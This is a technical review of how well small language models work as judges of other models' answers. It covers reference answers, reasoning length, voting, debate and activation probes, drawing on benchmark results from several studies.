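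The test used 11 open judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters, six of them small. It covered five datasets: the two parts of LLMBar and the samples of MT-Bench, InstruSum and HREF. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, and the averages weight the five datasets equally.

| Prompt | Reference from | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
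| Chain of thought | – | 82.0% | 60.1% | 75.4% | 69.1% | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| Base protocol | – | 83.1% | 61.7% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Self-written reference | the judge | 84.6% | 66.7% | 73.5% | 69.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| RefEval's rules without a reference | – | 83.4% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| PREPAIR | – | 81.7% | 71.5% | 72.6% | 68.8% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| Reference supplied, no guidance | GPT-4o | 85.5% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
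| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 84.6% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 80.4% | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 86.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 79.1% |

Supplying a reference without guidance raised the base protocol's average by 1.7 points, while RefEval raised it by 6.8. The 95% interval around RefEval's average is about ±1.5 points, far smaller than RefEval's lead over every prompt in the table except RefMatch.

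Without a reference, RefEval's general rules on facts and brevity added 1.4 of the 6.8 points gained over the base protocol. The remaining 5.4 come from the reference together with the instructions for using it.

The exact instructions strongly affect accuracy. Shi and colleagues also tried a variant that kept the base protocol's rules, supplied GPT-4o's reference and added a rule to judge whether each answer was as effective as the reference. It averaged only 75.2%. Unlike RefEval, this variant has no instructions to check facts against the reference or to penalize content that goes beyond it. Those two instructions probably explain much of RefEval's higher accuracy, especially on the adversarial pairs, where the variant scored 67.2% and RefEval 74.9%.

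RefEval scored 13.2 points higher than the base protocol on the adversarial pairs and 10.7 higher on HREF, but only 2.1 higher on MT-Bench. In many adversarial pairs, the worse answer contains more than the instruction asked for, so a rule against extra content helps the evaluator reject it. For an open-ended request, the same rule could penalize an answer for a useful idea that the reference lacks. The HREF sample leaves out brainstorming and open questions, so these tests provide little evidence of how large that problem is.

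### References for pointwise scoring

A reference answer might help even more when a judge scores one answer at a time, because the judge has no other answer to compare it with. Shi and colleagues adapted both the base protocol and RefEval to score each answer from 1 to 5, and counted the higher-scoring answer as the judge's choice.

With pointwise scoring and no reference, the 11 judges averaged 67.8%, compared with 72.3% for pairwise comparison. Pointwise scoring was 5 to 9 points worse on four of the five sets but better on the adversarial pairs, at 65.0% against 61.7%. Jeong and colleagues had also found pointwise scoring ahead on adversarial pairs and behind on MT-Bench. Their MT-Bench comparison was somewhat unfair to pointwise scoring, because they used whole-number scores, which often tie. Still, two separate experiments support the idea that judges are more distracted by polish when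 they compare answers directly.

RefEval raised pointwise accuracy by 5.8 points to 73.6%, a slightly smaller gain than in pairwise comparison. This made pointwise scoring about as accurate as pairwise comparison without a reference. Using it instead could save a lot of computation, because each answer needs only one score.

*MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural answers sound in 47 languages, suggests that a judge needs to compare an answer with another answer to the same prompt. Judges identified the preferred answer up to 18 points more often when they graded two answers together than when they graded each alone. Showing them three graded examples hardly narrowed the gap, which still averaged 15 points. A reference answer responds to the same prompt as the answer being graded, so it can provide some of the comparison that the generic examples lacked.

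In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well models write and edit texts, the judge also scored the answers in each pair, using a rubric and a reference. For texts written from start to finish, its preferences matched human ones in 92% of cases. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56%, not far above chance, without the reference. The effect is surprisingly large for such an open-ended task, but every reported figure is an even percentage, which suggests there were only about 50 pairs per task.

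### Weaker and better references

A small judge is much less appealing if its reference answers have to come from a leading model, so Shi and colleagues repeated the test for two judges with references from weaker models. Their averages for this test exclude HREF.

| Judge | No reference | Tülu-2-7B's reference | Mistral-Nemo-12B's reference | GPT-4o's reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.0% | 73.1% | 72.6% | 73.5% |
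| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.2% | 83.4% | 85.0% | 85.6% |

Reference answers from Tülu-2-7B, a model of the same size, gave Qwen-2.5-7B most of the gain that GPT-4o's did. Tülu-2-7B is a weak model, and as a judge in the 2024 comparison it averaged 51.4% with the base protocol, little better than guessing. An imperfect answer can apparently still show what kind of response the instruction calls for.

Some of the 2.1-point difference may come from the change in wording, because the prompt without a reference lacks RefEval's instruction to penalize extra content. A test with RefEval's prompt and an irrelevant reference would separate the two effects, but the published results don't include one. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the differences among the three reference writers are also small enough to be noise, since references from the weakest writer gave slightly better results than those from the middle one. Of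 the six small judges, Qwen-2.5-7B gained the least over the base protocol from GPT-4o's references, so a judge that depends more on the reference might lose more accuracy when given a bad one.

Tülu-2-7B's reference answers made practically no difference for Llama-3.1-70B. The paper's text makes the effect look larger because it compares 83.4%, an average over four sets, with a baseline of 80.3%, which is the model's accuracy on the adversarial pairs alone.

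An expert corrected 23 of GPT-4o's reference answers for the adversarial pairs without seeing the answers being judged or the labels. This raised RefEval's accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points for four strong judges. The 23 pairs are 7% of the set, so the correction must have fixed the judgments on about a quarter of them. The researchers had picked pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so GPT-4o's own score could hardly have gone down. The similar gains for the other three judges are better evidence that errors in the references had misled them.

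Prompts with references from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models were also more accurate than prompts without a reference, so the method doesn't require GPT-4o. Running the judge once with each of five references and taking a majority vote was only about 0.9 points more accurate than using a single reference.

### When the judge ignores the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do so by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with false ones. In one example, the question is about the best goalkeeper, and the reference changes from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge's task is to mark an answer as correct if it agrees with the reference, so it should accept Joyce John II and reject Buffon.

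Many judges failed to grade by the reference answer when it was false. On science questions with randomly swapped references, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 95.0% to 45.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The most common error was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. On another set of questions, the larger Qwen-2.5-32B lost more accuracy than the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Detailed instructions, worked examples and chain-of-thought prompts did little to reduce the loss, but a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason at length lost far less accuracy than the ordinary version.

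When Lee and colleagues instead changed the reference to match the judge's existing knowledge, the loss almost disappeared. The judges could therefore do the task but relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference. This can be useful in ordinary use, because it limits the effect of an absurd reference. But a reference is most needed when a small judge is confidently wrong, and the results suggest that the judge is also most likely to disregard the reference then.

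RefEval may be less vulnerable to the problem because its judge chooses the better of two answers and can also weigh other qualities. Nobody seems to have tested it with false references.

### How much of the judging the reference writer does

One objection to RefEval is that GPT-4o does the difficult part by working out what a good answer looks like, while the small judge only has to compare texts. If so, the 79.1% measures the two models together and is weak evidence of how well the small one can judge alone.

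The results partly support this. GPT-4o judging alone with the base protocol averaged 86.9% on the same five sets, almost 8 points more than the 11 judges averaged with GPT-4o's references. Someone who can afford to send every comparison to GPT-4o would get better verdicts by having it judge than by having it write references.

Having a large model write references for a small model to judge with mainly saves money, because one reference serves every comparison of answers to the same instruction. Shi and colleagues did this when they trained two small models on their own verdicts. Each model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 instructions and compared all ten pairs, making 600,000 comparisons. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, wrote the 60,000 references for about $40. After this training, Llama-3-8B scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval when it had judged with references and 67.5 when it had judged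 without them. For a single comparison of two answers, having GPT-4o write a reference saves little or nothing over asking it for the verdict.

The comparison with self-written references also weakens the objection. With the prompt that gives no guidance, the judges averaged 73.3% with their own references and 74.0% with GPT-4o's. The 2024 results showed a similarly small difference, 67.1% against 67.7%. Switching from that prompt to RefEval, with GPT-4o's references in both cases, raised the average by 5.1 points. How the judge used the reference therefore mattered much more on these sets than who wrote it. RefEval has not been tested with references that each small judge writes for itself. That test would matter most to users who chose a small judge for privacy.

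A shared reference could make all judges repeat the writer's mistakes, but it doesn't seem to have made their errors overlap more. Average agreement between two of the 11 judges rose from 76.6% with RefEval's general rules to 81.4% with the reference, but more accurate judges agree more often anyway. Two judges with independent errors would agree on 61% of pairs at an accuracy of 73.7% and on 67% at 79.1%. Actual agreement was well above these levels in both cases because the judges' errors overlap heavily.

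The objection is much stronger on harder questions. GPT-4o can handle most of the instructions in these five sets, so its references are usually right. On JudgeBench, almost half of its references would contain a wrong result, and a small judge that couldn't solve the problem itself would have no good way to tell which ones.

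## Longer reasoning, voting and debate among small judges

A small judge takes little computation to run, so a developer can use more computation on each verdict. The developer can have the judge write more reasoning first, take a majority vote over several of its verdicts, or have it exchange arguments with other small judges. Some of these methods have raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and others have lowered it.

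### Verdicts within 10 or 8,192 tokens

In June 2026 Laddha and colleagues published the broadest test of longer reasoning, using 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, each answered 32,412 questions from eight public test sets on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge marked all 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect in each setting.

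In one setting the judge had to reply with a single word and could write at most 10 tokens. In the other it explained its reasoning first and could write up to 8,192 tokens. For the longer replies, the researchers also switched on the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length as its developer trained it to do. Eleven small judges ran in both settings:

| Judge | All tasks, 10 tokens | All tasks, 8,192 | Math, 10 | Math, 8,192 | General, 10 | General, 8,192 |
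| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | 38.0% | 67.0% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.8% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | 94.1% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.9% | 79.9% | 78.3% | 89.2% | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.7% | 76.9% | 94.5% | 86.0% | 58.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
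| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 86.7% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0% | 87.4% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 88.2% | 87.6% | 95.6% | 95.1% | 83.4% | 82.7% |

The math and general columns each average three test sets equally. The general sets are HellaSwag (identifying the likely continuation of a story), WinoGrande (identifying the noun a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (giving true answers to questions that invite a common misconception). The figures for all tasks also include two science sets and weight every answer equally, so two large sets, HellaSwag and the math set GSM-Plus, make up 64% of the total.

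Laddha and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences between subjects. Of the 13 judges tested both with and without reasoning, including two with 14 billion parameters, eight did better at math with quick verdicts and eight did better at general tasks with reasoning. They argue that reasoning adds little in math because checking an answer mostly means matching a number, and that the difference comes from the task, not the judge's ability.

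The table suggests that the judge's ability matters too, since longer reasoning mostly helped where quick verdicts were poor. In math, every judge with less than 90% accuracy on quick verdicts improved with reasoning, and every judge above 94% got worse, including the two 14-billion-parameter models. On the general tasks, the six small judges that started below 75% gained 7 to 22 points, while the changes for the other five ranged from −8 to +3. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the explanation by subject, since it lost 2 points in math and 8 on the general tasks.

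Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 77.5% to 86.6% came entirely from non-math questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy rose from 60.8% to 85.9%. About 85% of the answers there were correct, so at least 24 points of its 39% error rate with quick verdicts came from rejecting correct answers. The prompt included the letter of the correct option, so a lack of scientific knowledge probably wasn't the cause. The model may have had trouble matching that letter to a longer written answer, and writing a few lines before the verdict may have been enough to fix that.

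Reasoning can also mislead a judge. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus fell from 96.0% to 85.5%, and the new errors were mostly on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the steps and accepted the result, despite instructions in the prompt to look only at the final answer.

It is less clear whether reasoning makes judges easier to sway with instructions. Laddha and colleagues gave five judges six different roles, such as a strict reviewer or a lenient teacher. For Phi-4-mini, the gap between its best and worst roles grew from 1.1 points with quick verdicts to 11.7 with reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap shrank from 10.5 to 6.2, and for Qwen3-4B from 1.4 to 0.3.

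### What the answer key does to the scores

All these judges could see the correct answer and, for math problems that had one, the published worked solution. Their task was to compare an answer with the key, which is much easier than deciding which of two answers is better without a key. So Llama-3.1-8B's 86.8% is not comparable with its accuracy on preference data, such as the 67.0% it averaged in *REIFE*.

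In *JUDGEBOARD*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked judges the same question, whether a single answer is correct, but without showing them the answer key. Llama-3.1-8B judged 63% of answers correctly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 97.9% when it gave quick verdicts with the key. Qwen3-8B scored 69% on GSM-Plus without the key and 94.5% with it. The samples without the key are small (136 and 88 answers, half of them wrong), and their answers came from a different model. Still, gaps of 25 to 35 points are too large to be due to chance.

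Accuracy with the answer key also needs a baseline. The larger of the two answering models solved 95% of GSM8K, so a judge that called every answer correct would be 95% accurate on that model's answers. The same judge would be 82% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 89% accurate on both sets combined. Qwen3-0.6B's quick verdicts were also 89% accurate on the combined set, no better than calling every answer correct.

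A judge that always answered "correct" would score about 68% across all eight test sets. Llama-3.2-1B scored lower than that in both settings, and Qwen3-0.6B scored just below it when giving quick verdicts. On ARC-Easy, always answering "correct" would score 85%, and none of the 16 judges exceeded 88.1%.

Oddly, the best judges on HellaSwag all scored between 79% and 80% with reasoning. These were every Qwen3 model from 4 to 14 billion parameters and all three 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 models. Laddha and colleagues attribute this limit to the common sense that the questions require, but a judge that is given the correct answer needs very little common sense to compare it with the one chosen.

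Errors in the labels may be a better explanation. A program labelled each written answer by extracting the chosen option and comparing it with the key. If it extracted the wrong letter, a judge that read the answer correctly would be marked wrong. Among the errors of the three best judges, 60–65% were cases of accepting an answer that the program had marked wrong. This is consistent with label errors but also with judges being too lenient, and only a manual check of the disputed answers could distinguish the two.

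### Agreement with human scores for summaries

The same 16 judges also scored 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, a collection that human experts had rated. The judges gave each summary 1 to 5 points for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They had no answer key this time, and each could write up to 8,192 tokens.

| Judge | Rank correlation with experts | Mean squared error |
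| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.430 | 1.11 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.375 | 1.35 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 0.325 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.324 | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.322 | 3.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.219 | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.078 | 1.41 |

The best judge overall, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, reached 0.520. Llama-3.2-3B marked 81.8% of answers correctly with an answer key and reasoning, but its scores for summaries were almost unrelated to the experts'. Qwen2.5-3B ranked summaries slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B did, but its scores were typically about two points off on a five-point scale (mean squared error 3.89). Qwen3-8B's agreement was highest on coherence (0.534) and lowest on fluency (0.357).

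Phi-4-mini-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4-mini that Microsoft trained to reason at length, agreed slightly less with the experts than the original did. On a second test, which compared the judges' scores for 80 conversations with those of two much larger models, the reasoning version had the higher correlation, 0.372 against 0.073. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and its two reasoning versions show the same reversal. Reasoning may have brought these judges' scores closer to the large models' scores but not to people's, although the two tests also cover different kinds of text.

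### Reasoning without an answer key

When a judge has to work out which answer is right itself, longer reasoning helps much more in math. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with their thinking mode on and off. The models chose between two answers, and every pair was run in both orders.

| Judge | Thinking | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Relative computation |
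| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% | 51.9% | 1 |
| | on | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% | 62.0% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | off | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% | 67.6% | 1 |
| | on | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1 |
| | on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

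All three judges gained about 10 points on average. The largest gains were in reasoning, which consists of math and code, and in hard chat, most of which comes from LLMBar. With thinking, Qwen3-4B got 22.5% of the hard chat cases right that it had missed without it, and got only 4.0% wrong that it had gotten right without it. Its verdict stayed the same after the answers swapped places in 91% of cases, up from 83%. Even with thinking, Qwen3-0.6B did no better than guessing on hard chat and safety.

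The answer key probably explains the contrast with the quick math verdicts above, because a judge only has to calculate and find the mistake when it doesn't have the key. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that also look at images, likewise found that thinking helped more with checkable problems than with open-ended answers. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) repeated the comparison for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and noted that larger judges had less room to improve because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

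The result is also much better than in *REIFE*, where chain-of-thought prompts slightly lowered the average accuracy of 25 open models. Those models were mostly following a request to explain themselves, whereas Alibaba had trained Qwen3 to reason before answering.

Bi and colleagues found no such benefit on competition math problems. Averaged over three subjects, turning on thinking mode changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 70.8% to 68.2% and Qwen3-8B's from 62.4% to 64.0%, and both changes were within sampling error. Their prompts encouraged step-by-step reasoning even with thinking mode off, which may have left little for it to add.

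### The cost of added reasoning

Jayarao and colleagues estimated computation by counting the arithmetic operations needed to read the prompt and write the reply. Leaving out a small term for very long texts, the cost is proportional to the total number of tokens, so

relative cost ≈ (L + T₁) / (L + T₀)

where L is the length of the prompt, T₁ is the length of the reply with thinking and T₀ is its length without. For Qwen3-4B on ordinary chat, T₁ is about 0.75 L and T₀ about 0.18 L, which gives a relative cost of 1.75 / 1.18 = 1.5. On the reasoning category T₁ is about 2.2 L, and the cost rises to 2.5.

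Thinking appears to add little compute here partly because the judge already wrote a fair amount without it. Its replies without thinking were 18% as long as the prompt, far longer than a bare verdict, so the comparison is between long and short explanations. The published estimates also list the same amount of compute for reading the prompt for all three models, which can't be right for models of such different sizes. The ratios within a single model should still be roughly correct.

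The number of operations also understates the waiting time, because a model processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel but writes its reply one token at a time. JudgeLM-7B, for example, was many times slower when it wrote out its reasons.

Laddha and colleagues give a much higher cost for reasoning, almost 800 times that of a quick verdict. Their figure assumes that the judge uses all 8,192 tokens and that reading the prompt is free. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, reasoning costs about 40 times as much as a quick verdict, and less if the judge stops early.

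Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking made better use of computation than the other methods they tried. For Qwen3-4B, thinking added 10.6 points with 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points with 8.2 times the computation. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 6.2 points with 1.4 times the computation, not counting the computation needed to write it. Thinking can also partly make up for a model's smaller size. Qwen3-1.7B with thinking came within about a point of Qwen3-4B without it.

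Rubrics added 4.9 points on average and did better than thinking on safety (95.3% against 87.7%). But the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of the test, and in some of them specified that the correct behavior is to refuse the request. In practice a judge would first have to work out whether a request should be refused, so the safety result overstates what a rubric can do.

### Why voting adds so little

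Laddha and colleagues took the five most accurate of their 16 judges, only one of which was small, and tried all ten possible panels of three. The best panel scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference of about 39 of the 64,824 verdicts. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time.

The judges mostly made the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the panel shares. If some of these shared mistakes are really errors in the labels, no panel could remove them. A panel of weaker judges with more varied errors might gain more from voting, but Laddha and colleagues did not test one.

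Repeated verdicts from one model did little better. When Jayarao and colleagues took three verdicts from each Qwen3 model with thinking turned off, the average gain was between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the method used three times the computation.

### Two debates with opposite results

In a debate each judge first gives a verdict with reasons, then reads the others' reasons and may change its mind. Both Laddha and colleagues and Bi and colleagues tested such debates. Gaurav Srivastava of Virginia Tech worked on both studies, but their results point in opposite directions:

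| Debate between | Answer key | Best member alone | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | shown | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | shown | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B | shown | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Copies of Qwen3-4B with different roles | hidden | 70.8% | 83.6% |
| Copies of Qwen3-8B with different roles | hidden | 62.4% | 85.1% |
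| Copies of Gemma-3-4B with different roles | hidden | 71.4% | 72.0% |

The first three rows come from Laddha and colleagues. Their debates ended when all three judges agreed, or with a majority vote after five rounds. Copies of the same model differed only in the randomness of their output. When the three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, wrong arguments led a correct copy to change its verdict in 35–40% of cases. The mixed group still scored a point above the average of its members, so a debate might help someone who doesn't know which judge is best, though the best judge alone would do better.

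The last three rows come from Bi and colleagues and are averages over three subjects from MATH, a set of competition problems. About half of the answers were wrong, so always saying "correct" would score about 50%. Each copy had a role, such as a "robust reasoner" that verifies every step, and the copies decided by majority vote after their discussion.

The hidden answer key is probably the main reason for the different results. A single Qwen3-8B caught only 13% of the wrong algebra answers and approved almost everything else. After a debate it caught 54% and still accepted nearly all the correct ones. Without the key, one judge may catch a faulty step that the others missed and give them something new to check. Judges who can all see the key usually disagree because one of them has misread something, so a debate uncovers little.

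The roles themselves are a less likely cause, because in all three subjects, Qwen3-8B without a debate ranked lower with each of the three roles than with the ordinary prompt.

The gains from debate are still hard to interpret. Bi and colleagues don't report a plain majority vote among the same copies, so some of the improvement may come from having several attempts. Qwen3-8B's starting score is suspiciously low, well below the smaller Qwen3-4B's, so debate may partly have made up for a problem in how the single judge ran. Debate also didn't help other model families. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed, while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4 lost 3 and 2 points. In *REIFE*, role-play debates also lowered average accuracy.

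Debate also takes the most computation of these methods. In Laddha and colleagues' setup, three judges write 18 replies for one verdict if they use every round, and each new prompt contains the previous arguments. In Bi and colleagues' test, a single Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 85.9%, about the same as the debate among copies of Qwen3-8B. The larger model needs more memory, but it uses only about three billion parameters per token, so one verdict takes far less computation than the debate.

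## Reading a judgment from a small model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that turns a model's activations, the numbers inside its layers, into a verdict. The judge doesn't have to write anything, whereas longer reasoning, voting and debate all make it write more. Probes are based on the idea that a small model may represent the quality of an answer better than it can state it. VERA relies on a similar idea when it uses activations to estimate whether a verdict is reliable.

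One reason to expect this is that a written score is a crude summary of the model's judgment. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models that rated single answers from 1 to 5. Prometheus 2 7B gave both answers in a pair the same score about 60% of the time, even though one was better. When it scored the same answer ten times with some randomness in its output, its most common score typically made up fewer than half of the ten.

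### From activations to a verdict

Building a probe for single answers takes four steps:

1. The developer runs the model over a prompt that contains an instruction, an answer and a question about the answer, such as whether it meets a certain criterion. The model's weights stay as they are.
2. Software saves the activations at one layer, often at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. This gives a list of numbers h, usually a few thousand long.
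3. The developer fits a classifier to examples with known labels.
4. For a new answer, the model processes the prompt once, and the classifier's output is the verdict.

The usual classifier is a linear probe:

P(good answer) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability, as before. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts only w and b.

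For pairwise comparison, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, run the model twice on the same two answers. One prompt ends by naming choice 1 as the better answer and the other by naming choice 2. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations at those last words, after subtracting the average for each ending, then

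P(answer 1 better) = σ(w·(h₁ − h₂))

The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the topic. Maiya and colleagues also tried a version without labels, which uses the direction in which these differences vary most. In models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, both versions reached an F1 of about 0.8 on MT-Bench and beat prompting.

### INSPECTOR and the capacity hypothesis

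*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluating an answer takes less capacity than writing one. A writer has to plan and produce a whole text, while an evaluator only has to notice faults in an existing one. If this "semantic capacity asymmetry" is real, a model too weak to write a sound critique may still contain the information needed for a sound verdict.

They tested the idea with INSPECTOR, a probing method they presented at ICLR 2026. Llama-3-8B answered questions from GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. For each aspect, the researchers kept the same number of answers at each score and trained probes on 80% of them to predict DeepSeek-V3's scores.

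The table gives the average F1 over the 15 combinations of aspect and question set. In the simpler task, a score of 4 or 5 counts as high and anything less as low.

| Model | High or low, prompted | High or low, probe | Exact score, prompted | Exact score, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 77.5 | 18.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.7 | 77.8 | 13.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.9 | 80.8 | 18.3 | 52.6 |
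| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 78.3 | 23.3 | 51.0 |

Rating every answer low would score 45, so the prompted models showed little ability to judge answer quality. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on the same few examples gave a score of 50.4, no better than prompting it.

DeepSeek-V3 would score 100 because it supplied the labels. The probes come fairly close to that on the high-or-low task but fall far short on exact scores. A coarse verdict can still be useful. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on answers that the Qwen3-1.7B probe had ranked highly, the trained model did about as well as when DeepSeek-V3 had done the ranking.

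These results are less solid than they look in the table, because the test sets have only 17 to 142 answers each and contain far more bad answers than normal use would. DeepSeek-V3 gave a low score for logic to 60% of the answers in the balanced test sets, but to only 15% of Llama-3-8B's original GSM8K answers. If a probe correctly classified 80% of the good answers and 80% of the bad ones, 86% of the answers it flagged as low in the balanced sets would really be low, compared with only 42% among the original answers.

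The probes also failed to transfer between two sets of math questions. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B probes on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, and vice versa. The average F1 on the high-or-low task fell from about 80 to 46, the score a probe would get by labeling everything low. They describe these results as comparable to those without a change of dataset, but this is inconsistent with their figures.

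This failure weakens the case for the hypothesis. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did almost as well as the 8-billion one. This could be because evaluation needs little capacity, but it could also be because the probes picked up simple cues specific to each dataset.

### A rubric probe as a training reward

In August 2026, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published a larger test. Their judges look at one answer and one criterion from a rubric and decide whether the answer meets it. If pⱼ is the probability that the answer meets criterion j and wⱼ is that criterion's weight, the answer's total score is

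R = Σ wⱼpⱼ / Σ wⱼ

A study compared three ways of getting a judgment from the same Qwen3 model: having it write a verdict, comparing its probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No", and fitting a linear probe to its internal activations. GPT-4o supplied the labels. One test used science questions, and the other, PointRubric, used general requests with six criteria each.

| Model | Science, written | Science, Yes/No | Science, probe | PointRubric, written | PointRubric, probe |
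| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.3 | 43.3 | 79.3 | 37.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3 | 44.9 | 83.5 | 51.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6 | 73.8 | 85.1 | 79.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9 | 75.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 91.4 |

The science figures are F1 averaged over met and unmet criteria, and the PointRubric figures are weighted accuracy. The probe scored higher in every comparison here, though only slightly for the 8B model on PointRubric. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the 1.7B model's written verdicts to 90.2 on PointRubric, higher than its probe's score, but raised their F1 to only 70.8 on science.

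Part of the probe's lead probably doesn't come from hidden knowledge. The errors in Qwen3-1.7B's written verdicts came mostly from saying "yes" too readily. Xie and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the probe's cut-off between "yes" and "no", but left the cut-off for the Yes/No probabilities at 50%. A better cut-off for those probabilities might have narrowed the gap. They also fitted a probe to each of the model's 28 layers. The probe on the first layer scored 73.8, compared with 83.3 for the layer they selected. Much of the signal is probably quite simple, because the model has done little processing by the first layer.

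Xie and colleagues then used several judges as the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. GPT-4o graded the trained model's answers to 100 new science questions:

| Source of the reward | Score after training | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B probe | 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.59 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B probe | 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-0.6B probe | 0.56 | 0.49 to 0.63 |
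| Qwen3-8B probe | 0.51 | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| No training | 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.30 |

The 1.7B probe seems about as good as the 8B judge that wrote its verdicts. It gave the best result, 5 points above the 8B judge, but the intervals overlap and each judge had only one training run. The probe took 2.3 hours of judging time instead of 25, partly because its model is smaller. The whole training run shortened less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because many judgments ran in parallel and the other parts of training still took time.

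Accuracy on fixed answers didn't predict which probe would give the best reward. The 8B probe was the most accurate of the four and gave the worst result. In a sample from late in training, it gave nearly every answer a score close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 among answers to the same question. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it would have magnified these tiny differences, and the model was probably learning from noise.

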